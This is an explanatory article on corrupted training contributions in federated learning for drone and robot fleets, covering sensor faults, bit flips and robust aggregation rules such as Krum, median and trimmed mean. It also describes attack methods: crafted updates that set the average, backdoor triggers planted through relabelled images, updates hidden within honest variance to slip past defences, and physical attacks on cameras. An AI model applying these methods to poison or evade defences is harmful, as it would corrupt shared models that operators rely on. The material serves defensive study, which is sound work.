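# Corrupted training contributions from drones, robots and embedded sensors in federated and distributed learning

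## How mobile devices train a shared model and where corruption enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices. Each device, whether a drone, a robot, a phone or a fixed sensor, trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the result to a server. The server merges the results into one shared model and sends it back to the devices for another round of training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, who had phones in mind, named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

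Federated training appeals to operators of drone fleets because each drone records only a small part of the world. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), the company Sherpa.ai divided aerial military photographs among four simulated drones. Its best small object detector scored about 53% higher on a standard accuracy measure after federated training than after one drone had trained alone, and nearly matched a detector trained on all the photographs in one place. Sherpa.ai was testing its own software with only four participants, so a real fleet may gain more or less.

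Merging also spreads mistakes. If one drone has mud on its lens, or someone has rewritten its software, its contribution still goes into the model that every other drone will use.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, written $w$. Training adjusts them in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey with authors from 25 institutions, break a round into five steps:

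1. The server selects some of the available devices. A phone usually counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current model $w_t$ and a training program.
3. Each selected device $k$ trains on its own data and arrives at its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The devices send their updates back and the server combines them. It may drop the slowest.
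5. The server changes the shared model accordingly.

An update is whatever the device sends in step 4, either its new weights or a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes with each parameter. In step 3 the device works through its data in small batches. For each batch $b$ it measures the model's error, the loss $\ell(w;b)$, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

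$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w;b)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It may go over its data several times before reporting.

The rule that combines the updates in step 4 is the aggregator. The standard one, federated averaging or FedAvg, takes a mean in which each device counts in proportion to the amount of data it holds. If $S_t$ is the set of devices taking part and device $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, then

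$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

When every device takes one step on all its data, this gives the same result as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. With more local steps, the two are no longer equivalent, but the devices need to communicate less often. McMahan and colleagues reported 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds.

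Averaging two neural networks doesn't always produce a useful one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but it performed better than either network on the full dataset when they had started from the same weights. The broadcast in step 2 therefore also gives all the devices the common starting point that averaging depends on.

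Fleets vary widely in size. A typical phone deployment uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to Avent and colleagues. A group of drones may have a handful of members and no separate server. In *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026), one palm-sized drone trains on its own images and also does the averaging for the rest.

### Why the server has only updates to go on

The method was originally meant to keep data on the device, because photographs and typed messages are private and often larger than the model. An update usually contains much less information about the data than the data themselves, and never more, but it can still leak some. In a simple language model, for example, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal which words the user typed. For drones, the radio link matters as much as privacy, since a small aircraft may not have the bandwidth to send thousands of aerial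 images to a base.

Because the training images stay on the devices, nobody at the server can look at them. Avent and colleagues give the example of a software bug that inverts the pixels of every image before training. In a data centre, an engineer would notice the bug after opening a few files, but here the server has no direct way to detect it. Some systems also use a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compare one device's update with another's.

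Comparing updates is hard even without encryption, because uncorrupted devices can send very different ones. Honest differences between devices' data are called heterogeneity. One drone may photograph harbours in fog while another photographs farmland in sunshine, from a different height and with a different camera. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main forms: devices may see different mixes of classes, different-looking examples of the same class, different relations between input and label, or different amounts of data, and all of these can change with place and time. Each device's training pulls the model towards what suits that device, so an honest update can be far from the others just because of where the drone was flying.

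Researchers usually simulate heterogeneity by splitting a public dataset unevenly across devices. They draw each device's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls the imbalance. A small $\alpha$ might leave one device with almost only images of trucks, while a large $\alpha$ gives every device roughly the same mix.

### From the scene to the server

A photograph passes through many parts of the system before it influences the shared model, and each part can fail or give an attacker access.

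The lens is the first part of a camera that light reaches. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list what can go wrong in each component of a vehicle camera. When the lens is out of focus, light from one point of the scene spreads over a small disc on the sensor, which softens edges. Heat can cause this by evaporating the lubricant in the focusing parts, and a broken vibration-reduction unit has a similar effect. Dirt blocks or scatters light over a patch of the image. It wipes off the outer glass, but removing it from between the lens elements may take a specialist. A sharp drop in the outside temperature causes condensation.

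Flying machines also raise dust that can obscure their own cameras. In *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) studied cameras for a spacecraft meant to hop across a comet, where its thrusters throw up dust that clings to the lens electrostatically. They note that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity used only its motion sensors during takeoff and landing, because dust would have blocked most of the camera's view.

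An attacker can tamper with a camera by covering its lens or, less conspicuously, by shining a pattern into it. *GhostImage* (2020) demonstrated that a projector can put false patterns into a camera's picture, using a beam narrow enough that bystanders don't see it. This is harder when the camera is moving, because the attacker has to keep the beam on it.

Motion blur occurs when a camera moves during an exposure, so that each point in the scene blurs into a streak. A drone shifts and rotates at the same time, so the streaks at the edge of the frame differ from those in the middle. According to *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026), this difference means that no single correction can sharpen the whole picture.

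An attacker can use sound to blur a camera's pictures. Many cameras stabilise their images with a gyroscope, which contains a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency shakes it, the gyroscope registers a movement that never happened, and the stabiliser moves the lens or the camera to compensate. *TPatch* (2024) used this effect to blur pictures. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used it in flight tests to swing a commercial drone's camera until the drone followed the wrong target. However, the most reliable version of their attack needs a small sound source attached to the drone.

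Deliberate blur of this kind need not look like the accidental sort. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulated a lens vibrating as $\alpha \sin(\omega t)$. Such a lens moves slowest at the two ends of its swing and spends most of the exposure there. Over whole cycles the displacement $x$ has the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\alpha^2 - x^2}},$$

which is lowest in the middle and shoots up at the ends, so the picture tends to double. Gaussian blur, a common stand-in for defocus, is densest in the middle. A technician holding the image might tell the two apart. The server never gets the image.

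An image sensor turns light into charge in millions of photodiodes and reads the charge out as numbers. Radiation can permanently alter a photodiode so that its output rises during the exposure even in darkness (a hot pixel), and a dead pixel stays black. The review *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) describes an experiment that kept sensors near sea level, underground, at 3,450 metres on the Jungfraujoch and aboard an aeroplane. Neutrons from cosmic rays were about ten times denser on the mountain than at sea level and a hundred times denser in the aeroplane, and the number of new defects rose with neutron density. A crop-spraying drone flying a few dozen metres up has an exposure much closer to that at sea level.

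A bad pixel also corrupts its neighbours, because each photodiode registers only red, green or blue and the camera fills in the missing colours from the surrounding pixels (demosaicing). A fault in the readout circuitry can disable an entire row or column. Cameras correct for known defects through calibration, but the sensor keeps changing afterwards, so the correction gradually becomes less accurate. This calibration drift adds the same slowly growing error to every picture from the device.

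Attackers can also corrupt images through the wiring behind the sensor, because a metal trace can act as an antenna. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, aimed radio interference at the cable between a sensor and its processor. The induced voltages changed pixel values in transit, which left noisy dots. They also wiped out some rows, which produced false strips of colour after demosaicing. The antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres away, much closer than an attacker would get to a drone in flight. The researchers could usually detect the interference from pixels that the manufacturer keeps permanently dark, but that check runs on the device, and the server receives the result only if the device reports it.

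The photograph then goes into memory, along with the model and, later, the update. Memory stores each number as a string of bits, and a neutron from cosmic radiation or an alpha particle from radioactive traces in the chip can flip a bit. Smaller memory cells and lower voltages make flips more likely. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an estimate that a network of more than ten million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month. It also cites a flip rate per bit that works out to roughly one flip a month for ten million 32-bit parameters, so the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

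Flips of this kind have consequences in aviation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 lurched at 35,000 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to Dewi Daniels, Airbus concluded that a recent software release for one of the flight-control computers was susceptible to particle-induced flips. The US investigation was still open when he wrote.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In a weight of 0.5 stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, changes it to $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, also found that some bits are harmless to flip and others catastrophic in networks that had finished training. Attackers can also flip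 bits using RowHammer, a technique that accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits change in adjacent rows, including rows the attacking program has no permission to access.

Most image training also needs labels, such as "truck" or "tree", and these can be wrong if a user taps the wrong button. Robots that learn by trial and error don't use labels, but they record which action led to which outcome, and that record can also be wrong. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) considers a robot with a failed motor on one wheel. Its motion no longer matches the command, so it learns the wrong lessons but keeps training and reporting like the other robots. The experiment simulated this fault by replacing one robot's actions with random ones.

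Somebody with access to the data can deliberately change the labels or insert a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model behaves normally except on images with the mark, which it classifies as birds. This hidden response is usually called a backdoor.

Local training turns the images and labels into an update. A processor fault or software bug during training can corrupt the update even if the data are perfect. Someone who has stolen the device or replaced its firmware can skip training and write any update they like.

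The radio link is the last place corruption can enter. Noise, interference and weak signal flip bits in transit, but most protocols attach a checksum to each packet and request another copy if it doesn't match. These errors therefore usually delay an update or prevent it from arriving. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of phones to drop out of any round. A damaged update gets through mainly when the damage occurred before the checksum was added. An attacker can also jam the link to block a device's updates, replay a message to pass off an old update as new, or, if the link lacks authentication, intercept an update and substitute their own.

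### Cause and reach

The corruptions in this catalogue differ in cause, which is either accidental or deliberate, and in reach, which is how much of the device's message they can change.

Reach has an exact definition. Write $A(w, D)$ for the update that the prescribed training program produces from model $w$ and dataset $D$. An honest device with data $D_k$ sends $A(w_t, D_k)$. Two threat models, that is, assumptions about what a corrupted device can do, loosen this to different degrees:

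- Under data poisoning, the device sends $A(w_t, D')$, where $D'$ may be any dataset whatever. The images and labels can be wrong in every possible way, but the device still runs the training program faithfully.
- Under a Byzantine failure, the device sends any list of numbers of the right length. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers a component that may output anything.

The word "poisoning" suggests a poisoner, and Avent and colleagues do define it in terms of an adversary. As a statement about reach, though, it fits a muddy lens just as well. Crossing cause with reach gives four cases:

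| | Reaches the training data only | Reaches the whole message |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A blurred lens: the pictures are poor, the training is correct | A bit flip in the outgoing update: the message may match no dataset at all |
| Intent | Relabelled images: the labels are false, the training is correct | A crafted update: the sender chooses every number |

Which column an error belongs in depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a stored photograph belongs in the left column, while a flipped bit in the finished update belongs in the right. The corrupted update need not match what any training data would produce, so the Byzantine model covers it and data poisoning does not, even though a single flip can produce only as many different messages as the update has bits.

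### One bad update in ten

Suppose ten drones hold equal numbers of images. The weights $n_k/n$ are then all one tenth and FedAvg becomes a plain mean, as it did in the *Tiny-DroNeRF* experiments. Consider a single parameter. Nine drones send 1.0. The tenth has a blurred lens and sends 0.4:

$$\frac{9 \times 1.0 + 0.4}{10} = 0.94$$

The shared model is slightly off. Now suppose the tenth drone sends −50, because somebody chose that number or because several bits flipped:

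$$\frac{9 \times 1.0 - 50}{10} = -4.1$$

Suppose nine sound drones each report a value of 1. An attacker who controls a tenth drone and knows what the others will report can set the mean of all ten to any value $v$, including one with the opposite sign, by sending $10v - 9$.

A large fleet dilutes accidental errors. Among a thousand devices, one stray −50 leaves the mean at 0.949, about as harmless as the blurred lens was among ten. Fleet size protects less against a deliberate attacker, who can bring the mean back to −4.1 by sending −5,099. If the server accepts each device's reported data size without checking it, an attacker can also gain weight by exaggerating $n_k$.

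These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and only measurement can show how much real blur shifts an update. They also leave out heterogeneity, the differences between the drones' local data. The 0.4 could equally have come from a drone with a clean lens over unfamiliar terrain, which would make it the most informative of the ten updates. A robust aggregator such as the median, which limits the influence of outlying updates, returns 1.0 in all of these cases, including the one with the clean lens.

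### From mild poisoning to four views

In 2016, McMahan and colleagues listed devices that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work. Three years later, Avent and colleagues addressed the problem, writing that accidentally noisy data or a distorted update can be viewed as "mild forms" of poisoning. One of their examples was a low-resolution camera with software that scales up its images. Accidents generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common. If they are mild forms of poisoning, a defence against attackers should handle them too.

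They doubted their own suggestion almost immediately, because federated learning had no demonstrably robust defences at the time and any that appeared might need too much computation. They added that federated averaging might already tolerate small amounts of noise, and left that for others to investigate.

There are four main views on how to handle corrupted devices. The most cautious is to treat every corrupted device as an adversary and use an aggregator that works no matter what the device sends. Another is to treat a faulty sensor as a data-quality problem, measure the quality of its data, and then clean the data or give them less weight. Defenders of ordinary averaging argue that common faults barely move the mean, while robust aggregators risk discarding honest but unusual devices. Others would identify the source of the corruption before responding, because a dirty lens needs cleaning,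 while a hijacked drone needs to be blocked from the fleet.

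## The case for treating every corrupted device as an adversary

When a drone sends −50, the server cannot determine whether a bit flipped, a programmer made a mistake or somebody stole the aircraft. Supporters of worst-case defences argue that it should not try to. The Byzantine model covers any message that a failing sensor or memory chip could cause, so the aggregator's guarantee depends on how many devices are corrupted, not on the cause. An aggregator that withstands every possible message from three devices therefore also withstands any combination of dirty lenses, bit flips and theft affecting those three.

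Researchers who take this view define failure broadly. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars et al., 2026) uses "Byzantine" for anything from an occasional hardware fault to an elaborate attack. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a survey that covers drone networks, groups corrupted, stale and malicious updates under one heading.

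### From generals to gradients

The Byzantine model was developed to deal with accidental faults. In the 1970s, computer scientists at SRI International in California worked on a NASA-funded aircraft-control computer that had to keep running after some of its processors failed. A broken processor was hard to handle when it gave different readings to different parts of the machine, because the working processors could then no longer agree with one another. In 1982, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, retold this as a story about generals camped around a city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, who represent the malfunctioning components. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

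Federated learning is easier than the Byzantine generals problem in one respect. Every device reports to one server, which the theory assumes to be reliable, so a corrupted device cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. In principle, an aggregator can therefore tolerate corruption in any share of the fleet below half, while the generals can tolerate traitors only if they make up less than a third of the group.

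Federated learning can't rely on the usual protection against failing computers, which is to have several of them do the same calculation and go with the majority. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every device would need all the data and would have to repeat all the work. The server also can't look for exact agreement, because honest updates differ.

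Blanchard and colleagues also proved that a single Byzantine device can control any weighted average whose weights are fixed and non-zero. The proof generalises the example of the drone that sends $10v - 9$ to set the mean of ten to $v$, and it holds for any number of parameters. Weighting by data size, as FedAvg does, is therefore no protection. The server could give the bad device a weight of zero, but only if it knew which device that was.

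The team's conference paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, late messages, biases in local datasets and attackers as causes of failure. Biased local data is an odd inclusion, because a drone that photographs only harbours is working correctly.

### How the main rules limit an outlier

Krum, an aggregator proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, keeps the one update that lies closest to the others. Two devices acting together can defeat a simpler rule that picks the update with the lowest total squared distance to all the rest. Suppose eight drones send 1, one attacker sends −50 and another sends −4.67, the mean of all ten values. The mean always has the lowest total squared distance, so the server picks −4.67.

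Krum prevents this by counting only near neighbours. Let $n$ be the number of updates, $V_i$ the update from device $i$, and $f$ the number of corrupted devices the server is set up to tolerate.

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$:
$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$
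3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

With $f = 2$, each honest drone in the example has six neighbours that sent the same value, so it scores 0. The planted −4.67 scores 193, so Krum does not select it. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so discards less of the fleet's work.

Krum's proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows at most three corrupted devices among ten. It also requires the honest updates to be random draws around one true gradient, with little scatter. With three corrupted devices, the true gradient must be more than nine times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest update. Larger batches reduce the scatter, but gradients shrink as training nears its goal, so the condition becomes harder to meet. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts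 Krum to tolerate any number of corrupted devices below half.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the $n$ values the devices sent and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. As long as corrupted devices are in the minority, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one lies at or above it, so attackers cannot move it outside the range of honest values.

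The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. In the definition in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024), the server removes the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values and averages the rest. If $\beta$ is at least $f$, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest values.

Taking the median of each parameter separately handles some hardware faults better than Krum does. Suppose one bit flips in each of ten drones' updates, each time in a different parameter. Krum selects a single drone's whole update, so the one it selects will contain an error. For each parameter, though, at least nine of the ten values are correct, and the other barely shifts the median. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that Krum loses its guarantee when corrupted values are scattered across devices in this way.

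Centred clipping limits how far any device can pull the result, without discarding anyone:

1. The server starts from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's result, and subtracts it from each update $x_i$.
2. If the difference is longer than a chosen radius $\tau$, the server shortens it to $\tau$ and keeps its direction.
3. It adds the average of these differences to $v$:
$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

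No device can contribute more than $\tau/n$ to the movement. The devices usually send a running average of their recent gradients (momentum). Averaging makes the honest updates less noisy, which makes a corrupted update harder to disguise as noise.

### What happens to rare terrain

Suppose seven drones send 1, two honest drones over rare terrain send 5, and one corrupted drone sends −50. An ideal aggregator would return 1.89, the mean of the nine honest drones. In the last column of the table, the corrupted drone sends a less obvious value, −1. Krum and Multi-Krum are set to tolerate one corrupted device, and centred clipping runs one iteration starting from $v = 1$ with $\tau = 2$.

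| Aggregator | Corrupted drone sends −50 | Corrupted drone sends −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal (mean of the nine honest drones) | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Plain mean of all ten | −3.30 | 1.60 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging nine updates | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut from each end | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Centred clipping | 1.20 | 1.20 |

All the robust aggregators limit the effect of the corrupted drone's −50, but most also lose some of the information about the rare terrain. Krum and the median lose all of it. The trimmed mean removes values from both ends, so it drops one of the two drones with data on the rare terrain along with the corrupted one. Centred clipping halves the influence of both those drones, and the corrupted drone's clipped value then cancels one of the halves.

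Multi-Krum gets the −50 case exactly right because the corrupted drone is much further out than the unusual ones. In the −1 case, the corrupted drone is closer to the majority than the unusual drones are, so Multi-Krum keeps it and discards one of them. The plain mean comes closest to the correct value under this mild corruption, a result that defenders of ordinary averaging can cite.

### What a robust aggregator promises

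Boudou and colleagues use a definition that covers many of these rules at once. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the updates. For any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them, let $\bar g_S$ be the group's mean and $\Sigma_S$ its covariance matrix, which records how its members differ. An aggregator $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set of updates and every such group,

$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa\, \lVert \Sigma_S \rVert_{\text{sp}}.$$

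The norm on the right is the group's variance along the direction where its members differ most. With one parameter, it is the ordinary variance. The condition has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which group is honest.

The squared distance between the result and the honest mean can be at most $\kappa$ times the variance among the honest devices. The nine honest drones in the example have a variance of 2.77. The median misses their mean by 0.89, or 0.79 when squared, which is 0.29 times the variance. No finite $\kappa$ exists for the plain mean, because a corrupted drone can move it any distance without changing the honest variance.

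A smaller $\kappa$ is better, but it cannot fall below $f/(n-2f)$. A fleet with only two opinions shows where this floor comes from. Let $n-f$ devices send 0 and $f$ devices send 1. If the zeros are the honest ones, their spread is nil and the aggregator has to return exactly 0. But the server would receive the same messages if the ones came from honest drones over rare terrain and $f$ of the zeros came from corrupted drones imitating the majority. The honest mean would then be $f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The aggregator still returns 0, so dividing its squared error by the variance gives

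$$\kappa \ge \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} = \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

For ten devices, the floor is 0.125 with one corrupted, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. The loss of rare terrain is built into the definition, because an aggregator that meets the definition must ignore a dissenting group of size $f$, honest or not, when every other device agrees exactly.

If half the devices may be corrupted, no aggregation rule can guarantee an error bounded by the spread of the honest values. Suppose five of ten devices send 0, the other five send 1, and either group may be corrupted. If the devices sending 0 are honest, their values have no spread, so the aggregator must return 0. If the devices sending 1 are honest, it must return 1 for the same reason. The aggregator receives identical messages in both cases, so no rule can be correct in both.

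Devices corrupted by accident count toward this limit along with those corrupted by attack, and accidents often affect many devices at once. The software bug that inverts every photograph would affect all drones with the same release, and a dust storm dirties every lens in the area. A bad software release may reach every device overnight, whereas an attacker has to take over devices one by one or find a flaw they share. If more than half the fleet has the same fault, the faulty drones look like the consensus, and a robust aggregator may throw out the sound ones.

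When fewer than half the devices are corrupted, some rules come close to the best possible $\kappa$ but take too long to compute. Boudou and colleagues analyse one that averages the group of $n-f$ updates with the smallest spread. It has to check ten groups if one of ten devices is corrupted, but about $5 \times 10^{20}$ if twenty of a hundred are. Even this rule returns only 1.22 when the corrupted drone in the rare-terrain example sends −1.

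### Faulty and malicious robots under one defence

*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the claim that protection against attackers also covers accidents. In simulation, 15 small robots drove around an arena and learned to predict one another's paths. They kept the shared model on a common ledger, with no central server, and updated it by merging their models whenever seven robots had submitted one. Under plain averaging, one faulty robot that sent random weights stopped training from converging.

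The researchers then made the ledger reject any model whose weights differed from the last shared model's by more than 0.05 on average, about five times the usual difference. With that check and a token system that penalised outlying submissions, up to seven faulty robots had little effect on the model's error. Fewer rounds of merging took place because fewer robots supplied usable models.

Malicious robots were more successful with a less active attack, in which they sent back the previous shared model unchanged. This usually passed the check and slowed the learning. The token system reliably penalised up to three malicious robots, but four could sometimes form a majority of the seven models in a round, after which the penalties no longer worked as intended.

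These results support the worst-case view for the simulated faults, but random weights are unusually easy to detect. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that an obstructed or damaged sensor might produce such weights. However, a robot with a blocked sensor would normally still start from the shared model and train on whatever the sensor recorded, so its update could be much closer to the other robots' updates and fall below the threshold. A robot that had frozen and kept resending an old model would get through just as the malicious ones did.

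### Guessing the number of corrupted devices

Krum and the trimmed mean need $f$ before training starts, but the server isn't given that number. In the tests described in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022), the researchers could set both rules from the expected number of malicious devices because they had planted the attackers themselves.

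A defence can fail if it is set for too few attackers. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) covers a drone network that learns to recognise fake GPS signals while attackers try to plant a backdoor. Each round had ten updates, and the researchers set Multi-Krum for two attackers. On their measure of how far the backdoor took hold, Multi-Krum scored 0.0005 with one attacker and 0.006 with two. With three it scored 0.16 and with four 0.28, close to the result for plain averaging. A jump like this can occur because a server that averages the eight best-scoring updates out of ten must include at least one from three attackers. Ordinary Krum stayed between 0.017 and 0.033 throughout, but it used only one drone's update in each round.

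If the server overestimates how many devices are corrupted, it discards information from honest ones. In the rare-terrain example, cutting two values from each end as a precaution removes both unusual drones' values and lowers the trimmed mean from 1.5 to 1.

Small fleets leave almost no room for either error. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), four participants trained a model to predict engine wear. The trimmed mean dropped the highest and lowest of the four values and averaged the middle two, which made it identical to the median. With two of the four participants malicious, both rules gave the same prediction error as plain averaging, 84.03. In a group of six, the median partly recovered, with an error of 37.3, while the trimmed mean stayed at 84. A drone group with only a few members is in a similar position.

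The median avoids the guess because it needs no count of corrupted devices. Centred clipping needs a radius instead, which the operator has to tune to the normal distance between updates. The 2022 study of quality challenges also tried running plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean in every round and keeping whichever result scored best on validation data. The operator then doesn't have to choose one rule, but the server needs data of its own, and Krum and the trimmed mean still need their settings.

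### When honest devices disagree

Heterogeneity is a more serious difficulty because the permitted error is $\kappa$ times the spread among the honest devices' contributions. Even the best aggregator therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a fleet whose drones collect very different data.

The effect was large in *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Krum on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 simulated devices. When the devices had similar data, replacing the updates from 10% of them with random noise lowered accuracy from 81% to 76%. When the data were very uneven (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), the same noise lowered it from 75% to 51%.

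Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) found that some robust aggregators fail on uneven data even when no device is corrupted. For example, if six of ten honest drones send 1 and the other four send 5, the mean is 2.6 but the median is 1, so 40% of the fleet has no influence on the result.

Attackers can also hide within the normal variation among honest updates. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* describes an attack in which they average the honest updates they can observe, then shift their own updates away from that average by a multiple of the honest standard deviation. They choose the multiple that does the most damage to the aggregation rule in use. The more the honest drones' updates differ, the further the attackers can shift theirs before they stand out.

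Defenders of robust aggregation reply with two main methods, both of which process the updates before aggregation. In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in pairs or other small groups, and applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the averages, which differ less than single updates do. In the fleet with six ones and four fives, the median of the five pair averages is 3 in about 95% of shuffles, far closer to the mean of 2.6 than the plain median of 1.

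With bucketing, however, a corrupted drone spoils its whole bucket. If the buckets are pairs, three corrupted drones among ten can spoil three of the five buckets, so the share of corrupted drones that the method can tolerate falls from just under a half to just under a quarter. Bucketing also doesn't always let a minority affect the result. In the original rare-terrain example, with two unusual drones and one that sends −50, the median of the pair averages is 1 however the server shuffles the drones.

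Nearest-neighbour mixing does better in this case. The server replaces each update with the mean of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. For each honest drone, the nearest nine updates are the nine honest ones, so its update becomes 1.89. The corrupted drone's update becomes −4.22, and the median of the ten is 1.89, exactly the honest mean.

In theory, mixing also brings the $\kappa$ of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean to the order of $f/n$, as long as corrupted devices stay well below half. Boudou and colleagues explain that an aggregator with $\kappa$ of this order achieves the lowest training error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant.

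Mixing cannot reduce the spread among the honest drones' values, and a corrupted drone whose value is close to most of the others still displaces an honest one whose value is further away. If the corrupted drone sends −1, mixing improves the median from 1 to 1.22 but worsens the trimmed mean from 1.5 to 1.31.

In experiments, these repairs have helped less than one might expect from their guarantees. *FedSECA* (2024) compared a new rule with ten existing ones, including centred clipping alone and with two kinds of bucketing. All ten failed against some attacks, and most failed from the start of training against three of the attacks. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reported mixed results. Krum held up against one recent attack on CIFAR-10 but collapsed on a set of clothing images when attackers kept their updates within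 the normal range of distances. The median and the trimmed mean also did well in some settings and failed in others. Plain averaging collapsed under several attacks but was competitive against one designed to keep its updates close to the honest ones.

Both works introduce a new defence that ranks at or near the top in most of their own comparisons. This is common in the field and is a reason to discount the winning margins. *ByzFL* (2025) is a software library that lets researchers compare different aggregators against different attacks using the same code.

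### Breaking the tie with outside data

The proof of the one-half limit assumes that the server has nothing but the updates. If it also has trustworthy data, it can tell which of two equal camps is right. An earlier defence called FLTrust works this way: the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to devices whose updates agree with its own. Operators who adopted federated learning to avoid collecting data may not have such a set, so Zhang and colleagues hand the task to an outside auditor that does. FL-OA, their system, runs as follows:

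1. The devices and the auditor all train from the current shared model. The training program includes extra terms that draw honest updates closer together.
2. The server forwards the devices' updates to the auditor. In each one, the auditor selects the 30% of parameters that are largest or deviate most from the other devices' values.
3. The auditor measures the angle between these parameters and its own update. The cosine of the angle becomes the device's weight, and an update that points the opposite way gets a weight of zero.
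4. The auditor rescales all the updates to the length of its own, and the server takes their weighted mean.

FL-OA kept working when most devices were malicious. In one test on CIFAR-10, malicious devices reversed the signs of half the parameters in their updates. With 70% of devices malicious and the data evenly spread, FL-OA's accuracy fell from 86% to 67%, while the same system with plain averaging fell from 85% to 20%. On very uneven data, FL-OA fell from 79% to 61% and plain averaging from 80% to 16%.

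Making the honest devices agree seems to have mattered as much as the audit. When half the devices sent random noise on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, FL-OA reached 43% accuracy, compared with 33% without the extra local training terms that encourage agreement. Those terms also appear to raise accuracy when no device attacks, so the ten-point gain is not all due to robustness. Zhang and colleagues also caution against comparing FL-OA's accuracy directly with that of other defences.

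The system assumes an honest auditor whose data resemble the fleet's, rather than an honest majority of devices. In the experiments, the auditor's images came from the same random split as the devices'. The auditor also has to see each device's update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

Rare terrain remains a problem, because an auditor with no pictures of it has no reason to favour the drones that have them. Zhang and colleagues found that when data was very uneven and there were no attackers, the audit excluded some honest devices whose updates strayed from the majority. Overall accuracy didn't fall, but accuracy could still have fallen on images that only the excluded devices had.

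## The case for treating faulty sensors as a data-quality problem

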